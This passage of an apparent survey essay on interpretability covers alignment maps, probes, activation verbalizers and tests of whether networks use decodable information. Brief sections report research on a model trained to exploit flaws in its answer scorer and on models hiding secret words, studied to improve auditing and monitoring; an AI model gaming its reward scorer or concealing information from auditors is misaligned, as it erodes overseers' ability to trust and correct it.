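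To make the same change in a network, a researcher has to find the variable in the hidden state. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns a hidden state into another vector of the same length, in which certain coordinates are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher applies φ to the hidden states for both texts and copies those coordinates from the second vector into the first. Applying φ⁻¹ to the changed vector gives an altered hidden state, and the remaining layers compute an output from it. The algorithm passes the test if its output matches the network's for every pair of texts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which they match.

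An alignment map is more demanding than an ordinary decoder, because it has to support writing a value as well as reading one. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test excludes nothing if φ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts do.
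- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some hidden state leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets its own neuron, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, and each layer has at least one neuron left over.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Because no two inputs share a hidden state, φ can act as a giant lookup table. It identifies the input, puts the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate, and keeps the remaining information in the others. Copying that coordinate from another input creates a combination that may never occur in normal use. The inverse map then sends this combination to a hidden state from which the remaining layers produce the algorithm's output. The third condition guarantees that such a state exists. As with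 the chess player's conversion, the map itself supplies the algorithm.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) read this theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality argument, because it works even when the definition requires matching causes and effects.

### Random networks that pass the test

A theorem that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps for the gift-giving task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their nonlinear maps were neural networks that can be run backwards. On models with random weights, these maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at every size, even though a random network can't do the task and so fails the theorem's last condition.

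The longer the model had trained, the simpler the map could be. For the largest model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, starting from the random weights. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close only when training was complete. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own, which started improving at around step 3,000. This suggests that training had put the variable into a simple form. Sutter and colleagues also found this intuitive, but said they could not justify it formally.

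A finding made with linear maps can also disappear with more powerful ones. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in the first two. The drop seemed to show where the network compared the objects. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers.

But the nonlinear maps failed on another algorithm for the same task, with about 50% accuracy, even though the theorem implies that a suitable map exists. In the gift-giving task, accuracy was low when the test texts used names that had not appeared in training.

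Restricting the maps to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no connections to later layers. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Copying the combined coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the model prefer "are" to "is". The map created this link between gender and verb, so the result wrongly suggests that the model chooses verbs by gender.

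They found such features in real models without adding any neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, a nearly minimal extension of a rotation found two dimensions that seemed to hold the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Changing them changed the tens digit as expected. But when they removed both dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model didn't need them.

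### Is linear too strict?

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as directions, or as flat subspaces with a few dimensions, in the space of hidden states. If it is true, linear probes are the natural family of decoders. Othello-GPT was an early test of the hypothesis.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to read disc colors from the network. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network but about 25% wrong on the random one, so their extra power was not enough to work out the board without the trained network. Li and colleagues then altered the hidden states until the probe's output changed to a different color for one disc, and the network's predictions changed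 to moves that were legal on the altered board.

They concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg introduced the labels by player that linear probes can read, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). With these probes, they could flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector at each layer. The network then made an average of 0.10 errors in predicting which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 0.12 using the earlier method and 2.72 without intervention. However, in the second half of the game the network often settled on the legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable, so it probably has other ways of finding them too.

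This history supports the hypothesis, but using linear probes alone is risky, because researchers had recovered the board with nonlinear probes before anyone thought of the right labels.

Some features take more than one direction to represent. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models represented the days of the week on a circle and computed "5 days after Friday" by rotating it. It also reports a spherical representation of the sky. According to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a model that breaks lines of text represents the character count along a curve that ripples through several dimensions. The ripples keep different counts distinguishable without using a separate dimension for each.

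A linear probe can still read some facts from a curved shape. When the seven days lie in order around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so a linear probe can name the day. But no line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. If the network stored the day only on this circle, a linear probe could not directly read whether a class held on those three days meets that day.

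We can also read too much into the shape of a representation. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved hidden states gradually around the weekday circle and found that the model's behavior changed in steps, as if there were seven separate states. They found nothing represented between the days, neither the time of day nor uncertainty about which day it was. A decoder that reported a position partway between Tuesday and Wednesday would be reporting a quantity that the network apparently doesn't represent.

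Whether these cases refute the hypothesis depends on its wording. If "linear" allows features with several dimensions, a circle in a plane can still fit the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a nonlinear form in which the direction of a vector identifies a symbol and its length identifies the symbol's position. But they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a variable that affects behavior has a truly nonlinear form, so linear probes are a reasonable first choice for a language model.

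### What the best Go program knows

Decoders also differ in how long they may run. Alignment researchers have debated this in connection with the challenge of learning everything the best Go program knows about Go.

One objection was that a program with enough computing time need not know anything at first. The best program might train a network like AlphaZero for a million years and then use it to play. Before that training, the program knows less about Go than a human player does. The researcher defending the challenge answered that the program knows what its trained network knows. It must also know the rules and how to win, since it simulates games and decides who won.

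A critic disagreed on both points, saying that to know a fact is to have a mental model that matches reality fairly well and from which the fact can be "fairly easily extracted". In the critic's view, the trained network knows a lot about Go in the way a dog knows a lot about running. The training program only produces the network, as evolution produces animals that avoid death without knowing what death is. The defender pointed out that the rules are easy to extract from the simulator. The critic replied that a simulator is too simple to count as a mental model, and that without a condition like this even rocks would know the laws of physics.

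The critic's condition about mental models excludes the simulator, but "fairly easily" leaves the choice of decoders open. A decoder allowed to run for a million years can get nearly everything from the rules alone by doing the training itself, while one limited to a minute can get only what the network and a minute of search provide. Another suggestion in the debate, that the program knows different things at different times, fits this dependence on time better. On that view, the task is to find what the program always knows and a quick way to discover what it knows at a given moment.

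The challenge also implies its own decoder family, because a person has to end up with the knowledge. Some of it may resemble an athlete's instincts, which are hard to put into words. The defender thought even this kind of knowledge could be put in a form such as "it's a good idea to do x in case y", but expected the whole project to take at least ten person-years.

### Three ways to choose

One way to choose a family of decoders is by purpose. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted maps as a minimal definition of running an algorithm, because the maps give control over the network. But they deny that every claim meeting this definition explains something. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, so the useful maps are those that still work in these cases. For example, a map that finds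 where a model checks whether a price lies between two limits should work for prices in Turkish lira as well as Canadian dollars. The maps that failed on new names would fail this test.

Which family of decoders to count depends on the purpose. To judge whether a customer can get dangerous instructions from a model, an analyst should count the prompts the customer can type. If the weights might leak, the analyst should also count further training. Two analysts can then disagree about what the network "knows" while agreeing on all the facts, as long as each names the family they used.

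If there is no single purpose, a researcher can report the best accuracy at each level of decoder complexity. Sutter and colleagues partly do this for Pythia, and their results are far more informative than the 100% alone. But the researcher still has to choose how to measure complexity. Length, running time and the number of training examples can rank the same decoders differently.

The remaining option is to run the same decoders on an untrained copy of the network. For the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer maps did equally well on both copies, so their success is not evidence of anything the network learned. The linear maps did much better on the trained model. This comparison takes little compute and exposes decoders that compute the answer themselves, but the difference in accuracy can be misleading. The two smallest Pythia models had lower accuracy after training than with random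 weights, yet it would be odd to conclude that the random networks knew more. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training had compressed the models' hidden states into few directions, which made the information harder for the map to extract.

### An encrypted answer

A harder test is a network whose answers are correct but encrypted. In 2009 Craig Gentry announced the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. As Aaronson notes, the result looks like gibberish to whoever computes it, but someone with the key can read it.

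Return to the company that gives each of its 1,000 employees a random 20-bit code. Suppose it encrypts the codes in this way and builds them into a network. Asked which of two employees has the larger code, the network compares the encrypted codes and outputs an encrypted answer. No layer holds the answer in plain form, and the private key is not in the network. If the encryption is secure, the six families give these results:

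| Decoder family | Can it recover the answers? |
|---|---|
| The model's own outputs | No, because they stay encrypted |
| Linear probes | No. If one could, an attacker could find it by training |
| Nonlinear probes with a charge | Yes if the charge is for length, no if it is for finding the probe |
| What the later layers could compute | Yes if they are large enough to decrypt and may have any weights, no with their actual weights |
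| Every efficient program | Yes for one fixed key, no if the key is random |
| The decoders a user has | Only if the user has the key |

The third row shows why it matters whether we measure a decoder by its length or by the effort needed to train it. Writing the key into a decoder adds little to its length, as in the earlier case of encrypted codes. If the key's seed and the decryption program together take 3,256 bits, a graph of accuracy against length would jump to 100% at that point or earlier. Without the network, a decoder would need about 8,500 bits to store the order of the codes. A graph of accuracy against training effort would stay near 50% for any feasible amount of training, and this is the only one of the two graphs that an analyst without the key could draw.

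Anyone who has the key can compare the network with an untrained copy. Decrypting the output of a network with random weights gives only guesses, so the correct answers must come from the network that holds the codes. Sutter and colleagues' eight-layer maps, by contrast, worked equally well on random networks. Comparing the network with an untrained copy still can't show whether anyone has the key, or whether a decoder that needs it should count.

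Which decoders should count depends on the purpose. For an employee who wants to find out whose code is larger, the network may as well not know, because the employee can't get the answer from it. A security officer deciding whether to publish the weights should assume that the key might leak, and treat the network as a copy of the codes' order. If the company added the key and the decryption program to the network's final layers, the network would answer in plain text. It would then count as knowing even under the narrowest family of decoders, although it would have gained no information about the codes.

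## What can be learned when the decoder is itself a language model?

When the decoder is a language model, a researcher copies a hidden state from the model under study (the target) into a second language model (the verbalizer) and asks it a question about that state in plain English. The verbalizer can attempt any question, whereas a probe needs new labeled examples for every property. But the verbalizer has already learned many facts in training. If the target answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and the verbalizer answers "Canberra" when given the target's hidden state, that answer may come from the verbalizer's training instead of the hidden state.

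### Inserting a hidden state

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, use a verbalizer without training it for the task. They take the target's hidden state at one token, usually the last, and write it over one of the verbalizer's hidden states while the verbalizer processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The verbalizer then continues the text as usual. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that this needs no training if the two models are identical. Otherwise, researchers have to fit a map from one model's hidden states to the other's.

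Other methods train the verbalizer. In 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt released LatentQA, a dataset that pairs hidden states from conversations with questions about the instructions the assistant was given, such as what tone to adopt. Their method, latent interpretation tuning, inserts the hidden states for all the input's tokens into the verbalizer and fine-tunes it to answer the questions. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) expanded the training to about a million examples. Its verbalizers also learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text and to predict the words just before or after the tokens whose hidden states they received.

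An activation oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each inserted state. If h is the oracle's own hidden state at a placeholder and v is the target's hidden state, the oracle continues with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The scaling gives the inserted vector the same length as h, whichever layer it came from.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe hidden states without being asked questions about them. One network, the verbalizer, writes a short description of a hidden state, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the verbalizer when this vector is close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden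 states.

### Where the answer comes from

When a verbalizer answers correctly, the target may have computed the answer and encoded it in the hidden state. The verbalizer may instead have recovered the input text from the hidden state and computed the answer itself, which researchers call text inversion. Or it may have relied on what it learned in its own training.

Text inversion is a realistic possibility, since a transformer's hidden states usually determine its prompt. Activation oracles are even trained to do it. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) counts about 600,000 training examples in which the oracle has to produce nearby words. Random labels can expose a small probe that memorizes, but they don't help much here, because the verbalizer may have learned the real answers before the experiment began.

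Li and colleagues tested these explanations on six tasks that earlier research had used to evaluate verbalizers. Each task covers one kind of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B each served as both target and verbalizer. For comparison, each model also received only the input text and the question, with no hidden states. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

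| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Latent interpretation tuning | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes scored lowest even though it had many attempts at each question. The researchers inserted the hidden state at every layer of the verbalizer in turn, and counted Patchscopes as correct if any output contained the right answer.

Overall, a model can do as well on these tasks without any hidden states, so a high score is not evidence that a verbalizer reads the target's knowledge. But these scores don't prove that the trained verbalizer ignored what the target had computed, since the Llama verbalizer beat the text-only model on athletes' sports by 0.84 to 0.76.

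For the inversion test, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from Llama's hidden states at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the text was reconstructed from the hidden states of all tokens, Llama again averaged 0.64 over the six tasks. When it was reconstructed from the hidden state of only one token, Llama averaged 0.31 with the better of two inversion models. Patchscopes averaged about 0.10 when it was also limited to layer 15 and a single insertion point. So the hidden states preserve enough of the text to account for most of the verbalizers' success.

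### Invented people

The third test used facts that the verbalizer could not have known. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favorite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned target models on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fit the stereotypes for each name. A verbalizer trained by latent interpretation tuning got 72% of the countries right, although it had never seen the biographies. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target on the shuffled biographies, the verbalizer got 3% right. Its answers fit the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned.

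In another version, Li and colleagues used only made-up names and attributes, and varied which of the two models had learned the facts. The table shows the average accuracy over the six attributes.

| Target learned the facts | Verbalizer learned the facts | Latent interpretation tuning | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.37 |

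The zeros in the first row may not be decisive, because the hidden states may not have held much to read. A logistic-regression probe that the researchers trained on such a target's hidden states got only 18% to 38% of the attributes right, with at most ten possible answers to each question.

The last row is harder to dismiss, because the verbalizer did about as well with a target that had never been trained on these people as with one that had. Some of the correct answers in the last two rows were probably guesses, since each question had so few possible answers. But the comparison gives no sign that the target's knowledge contributed anything, and the verbalizer needed only to identify the name.

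### Facts that the input does not contain

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled experiment with activation oracles. The input was only "My name is" followed by an invented name. The oracles had trained on hidden states from the original models, before those models learned about the people. For the open models, the oracles answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for verbalizers without this training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. The open models themselves answered over 80% correctly, so the oracles missed most of what these targets could state. Training could also make an oracle better at guessing, so a target that had not learned the facts would have been a more informative comparison.

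Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used three copies of each of four open models, fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The verbalizers came from natural language autoencoders trained on the original models, and had never received a hidden state from the fine-tuned copies.

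All three copies of a model received the same prompts, which contained none of the copies' words. At the tokens of these prompts, the verbalizer named the copy's own word in 12% to 25% of its descriptions, and another copy's word in at most 2.8%. The prompts were the same for every copy, so they had no mutual information with the word. The verbalizer was also the same, so the difference must have come from the hidden states, and ultimately from the weights that fine-tuning had changed.

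This is the best evidence that a verbalizer can convey something about its target beyond the input. It doesn't quite show that the hidden states contained the word "moon". They might have contained only traces of tides and the night sky, from which the verbalizer inferred the word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could draw inferences beyond what the hidden state encodes. In that case the clues would still have come from the target, but the answer would be partly the verbalizer's own inference.

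Jakkli and colleagues ran a similar test with less success. They gave Qwen3-32B math problems that were either complete or missing a key number, and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in its responses to both. The oracle was given the hidden states for these phrases, and in 53 of 54 cases it gave the same answer for both versions about whether information was missing. In another test, they altered the model's hidden states slightly to make it talk like a pirate. The oracle detected this before the text had visibly changed, while a language model that read only the text did not.

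Facts added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to read. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested verbalizers on behavior that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behavior. It was no more accurate with access to an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The verbalizers' descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behavior, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

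### When the verbalizer is a copy of the target

Researchers often build the verbalizer from the target model so that it can interpret the hidden states more easily, but this also gives the verbalizer the target's knowledge.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Part of its training data described a fictional Oxford study of these flaws. They trained a natural language autoencoder on ordinary text that didn't mention the study, yet its descriptions sometimes named it. However, the verbalizer that wrote them had started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already held information from the same documents. The descriptions can therefore help an auditor find out what the altered model learned, but they are much weaker evidence that the information was in the hidden states.

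Jakkli and colleagues encountered the same problem with facts that Chinese models tend to withhold, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Their oracle came from the same Qwen model as the target, and it revealed the censored information more readily without hidden states than with them. Training it to answer questions had apparently weakened its own censorship.

### Text that a small model can't use

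The text-only comparison also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the original text. However, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

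The text therefore contained information that Qwen could not use when asked directly. In V-information terms, the descriptions made that information usable for Qwen, as decryption makes a message usable. This doesn't show how much of the processing Qwen had done before the verbalizer read its hidden states, because the verbalizer is a copy of Qwen with further training and may have done some of it.

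Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that adding hidden states to a transcript can improve a monitor's performance only on claims that the transcript does not settle. A transcript settles a claim if the claim is true in every run of the model that could have produced that transcript. This notion of settling a claim resembles implicit knowledge and has the same limitation, since a reader with limited computing power may benefit from hidden states even when the transcript settles the claim.

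### Fluent but false descriptions

A verbalizer that reads the hidden state can still describe it wrongly. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a hidden state, which a false description can also do. Denamganaï's experiment on one released autoencoder supports this objection. The reconstructor produced a vector from each description, and the description was scored by how closely that vector matched the real hidden state. The right description scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than versions with a single claim changed only 60.2% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The second test used 35 conversations and had a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

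Asking several times can filter out some errors. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested an oracle on naming a model's secret word, and 46.6% of its single answers were right. Among the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but these were only 19.4% of all cases. Agreement can't identify the source of an answer, though, because a verbalizer that has already learned the capital of Australia will answer "Canberra" every time.

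### Controls for a knowledgeable decoder

Before claiming that the model that answered "Sydney" has "Canberra" in its hidden states, a researcher has to ask the verbalizer the same question without giving it those states. The conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) recommends this as a standard check, along with tests that a verbalizer can't pass by text inversion. A strong language model should also try to answer the question from the input text alone. For a famous capital, both would answer correctly, so the verbalizer's answer with the hidden states wouldn't show that they contain "Canberra".

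Facts that the verbalizer can't know are more informative. The random 20-bit codes of the company's employees would work well if the company draws them after the verbalizer's training ends. Li and colleagues also suggest using real events recent enough that only the target could have learned about them. Invented facts are safe to use only if the verbalizer can't guess them from stereotypes or a short list of possible answers.

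Researchers also need to compare the target with a model that lacks the fact or learned a different one. Suppose they train another copy of the company's network on the same employees with the codes shuffled, then give the verbalizer hidden states from both copies for the same question. If the verbalizer outputs the code that each copy learned, its answers depend on what the target learned. If it outputs the same code for both, as Li and colleagues' verbalizer would have done for the invented people it had been trained on, the answer comes from the verbalizer itself.

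This control is harder to apply to ordinary knowledge. A researcher could fine-tune a copy of the target on the false claim that Ottawa is the capital of Australia and check whether the verbalizer's answer changes from "Canberra" to "Ottawa". A change would show that the verbalizer can read this kind of fact from hidden states when fine-tuning has put it there, but not that the original model's hidden states contained "Canberra". The verbalizer might answer from its own knowledge when the hidden states don't contain the fact.

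## Must a network use information in order to know it?

Suppose the controls succeed, and a researcher shows that the hidden states of the model that answers "Sydney" contain "Canberra". The later layers may still not use that information. On one view, a network knows whatever an outside decoder can easily extract from it, whether or not the network uses it. On another, information counts as knowledge only if it guides what the network does.

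### The case for extraction alone

Hewitt defends the first view by pointing to how people use networks. Developers fine-tune a network like BERT for new tasks, or feed one of its middle layers into a different system, and may never look at its original predictions. A property that did not affect those predictions can matter a great deal in the adapted system. Someone who doesn't yet know what a network will be used for therefore has good reason to find out what is easy to extract from it. Hewitt agrees that studies of which information a network uses are important for people who rely on its own outputs.

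This is a strong argument for measuring what can be extracted from a network, but a weaker one for calling that the network's knowledge. A box of unsorted survey forms can also be used in many later projects, but we wouldn't usually say the box knows the results. The argument is also weaker for a chatbot, whose users mostly see only its outputs.

### Knowledge that guides action

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, considered defining knowledge as whatever brings about effective, goal-directed action. One example is a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At first the computer is about equally likely to succeed wherever the satellite is. As it collects observations, it commits to one position, so it will do well if the satellite is there and badly if it is anywhere else. Flint took this growing dependence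 on the state of the world as a sign of knowledge.

The proposed test is to "kidnap" the system. A go-kart with a camera is entering a right turn when someone freezes the world and replaces the turn with a left one. The go-kart has already started preparing to turn right, so it handles the left turn worse than it would have after a normal approach. The size of this drop in performance indicates how much it knew about the track. A simpler go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. The swap makes no difference to it, even if it carries a hard drive that records everything its sensors detect. If knowledge is measured by mutual information, the recording go-kart knows more than the one that plans its turns, a mistake the new definition avoids.

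Flint then found a counterexample. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on it, so by this definition the crew's work produced no knowledge. Yet anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen an accurate map. The commenter Charlie Steiner suggested that we count the map as knowledge because we expect there to be people around who can read maps. Unused information can then still be knowledge if it is in a form that its likely readers can use. In a network, the later layers correspond to these likely readers, while a probe corresponds to a reader that a researcher adds afterwards.

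### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) discusses a record that someone does use. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. The notebook counts as part of his memory because he always has it with him, routinely consults it, finds entries easily and trusts what he reads. An encyclopedia he owned but rarely opened would not count.

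Inga believes the address even while she is asleep. Philosophers call this kind of belief dispositional, since it consists partly in what she would say or do if the subject came up. So even if knowing a fact requires using it, the fact doesn't have to affect every output. If a model doesn't use "Canberra" while explaining how to boil an egg, that isn't evidence that it doesn't know the capital of Australia. The "Sydney" case is different, because the user asked for the capital and the information still had no effect. This is like Otto failing to look up a notebook entry on his way to the museum.

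*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies a related idea, Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, to language models. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up. It merely conforms to a rule if its behavior fits the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat". Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A network has it if an internal structure that corresponds to the rule causes the behavior, though the rule isn't stored in readable form.

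Budding cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model to associate the Eiffel Tower with Berlin instead of Paris. Afterwards the model wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If one edit changes several related answers, those answers probably depend on a shared structure. Budding considers the evidence preliminary and notes that some philosophers would not call such a structure knowledge, because a system can have it without the concepts needed to state the rule.

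### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief:

- Accuracy: what a decoder reads from the state is mostly true, on questions where the model should have learned the answer.
- Coherence: the state assigns opposite values to a sentence and its negation, gives the same value to two wordings of one claim, and also covers combinations such as "A and B".
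- Uniformity: the same decoder works for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy is not enough, because other properties coincide with truth on any practical test set. Researchers have to test on settled facts, and nearly all settled facts are also easy to check online and widely believed. Coherence doesn't rule out these other properties, since what most people believe about simple matters is fairly consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore want evidence that the model uses the state as a guide to what is true.

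But it is hard to say what that use should look like. If a researcher changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". A belief has no such fixed effect, because an honest model and a lying one would both rely on true beliefs but give opposite answers.

A state can also influence the output without being a belief. Suppose a story says that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* reports that three language models store the colors in a form that doesn't mark whether they belong to Anna's belief or to reality. When the researchers replaced the part of the hidden state that carried the real color with the part that carried a believed color, the models' answers about reality moved 87% to 95% of the way to the believed color. The stored "blue" can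 therefore affect what a model writes even though the model doesn't treat it as the cup's real color.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four conditions with linear probes. In large models the probes distinguished true from false statements well, and changing the hidden states along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, but Herrmann and Levinstein don't require perfect coherence, which humans also lack.

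### Removing what a probe reads

One way to test use is to delete a property from the hidden states and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. If a linear probe reads the property along a direction w of length 1, replacing each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w

leaves nothing for that probe to read. Other directions may still reveal the property, so the researchers train another probe on the altered states and remove its direction as well. They stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. The rest of the network then runs on the altered states.

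Any damage to the hidden states might hurt performance, so, as a control, the researchers remove the same number of random directions. In a second control, they give the correct labels back to the network and retrain its final step. If performance recovers, the loss of the property was enough to explain the drop.

The table shows results for BERT's last hidden state, in percentages. BERT's accuracy was so high to begin with because it could see the word it had to predict.

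| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words predicted before removal | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe on BERT could usually tell whether a word began a phrase, but deleting that information did no harm to word prediction, so BERT's final step made no detectable use of it. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt word prediction.

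But this result applies only to the last step. When the word was hidden from BERT, removing phrase boundaries from earlier layers did make its predictions worse. The effects were modest, and largest around the middle of the network. BERT may have used the boundaries there, leaving information about them that was not needed for the final step. The method also removes only information that linear probes can find.

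Removing too much causes the opposite problem. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with 45 detailed part-of-speech tags. The original method needed 765 projections, although BERT's hidden states have only 768 numbers. Word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 14.6%, but removing random directions reduced it further, to 4.9%, so the drop did not show that BERT uses parts of speech. A gentler method removes one direction per tag, based on the average hidden state for that tag. It reduced accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% for random directions, which is good evidence that BERT does use parts of speech.

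Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest the phrase boundaries. Removing too much information is less of a concern there, because it would tend to make an unused property look used, and word prediction did not get worse at all.

### Replacing Texas with California

Researchers can also overwrite a property with a different value and check whether the output changes as the new value implies. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", the model presumably has to identify Texas first, although the text doesn't mention it.

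Their decoder, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a hidden state will tend to make the model output. It relies on the average effect that small changes at that layer have on the final layer. At the token "Dallas", the lens ranked "Texas" highly from layer 6 of 34. The lens also assigns each word a direction at each layer. If d₁ is the direction for "Texas" and d₂ the one for "California", both of length 1, the edit is

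h′ = h − (h · d₁)d₁ + s|h · d₁|d₂

This removes the "Texas" component and adds s times as much of "California". With s = 4 at layer 21, the model's answer changed from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). The researchers had inserted "California", not "Sacramento", so the later layers must have used the inserted state to find its capital. On a larger set of questions about cities and their states or countries, these swaps could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time.

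The lens could also read "Texas" at the last token of the text, just before the answer, but edits showed that the model did not use it there. So the same fact was decodable in two places while the model answered one question, but the answer depended on only one of them.

The swap changes the system's internal state and keeps the text the same, whereas Flint's kidnapping in the go-kart test changes the world and keeps the internal state the same. Both test whether the system's behavior follows its internal state.

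The effect of an edit also depends on when it is made. In country–capital questions, edits to the country's hidden state stopped working after layer 21 or 22, because later tokens had already received its information. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports a similar decline in models that reason through a series of hidden states instead of written text. Swapping in the state from another problem produced that problem's answer in 90% of cases at the start of the series, but in 0.5% by the fifth hidden step.

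### When an edit has no effect

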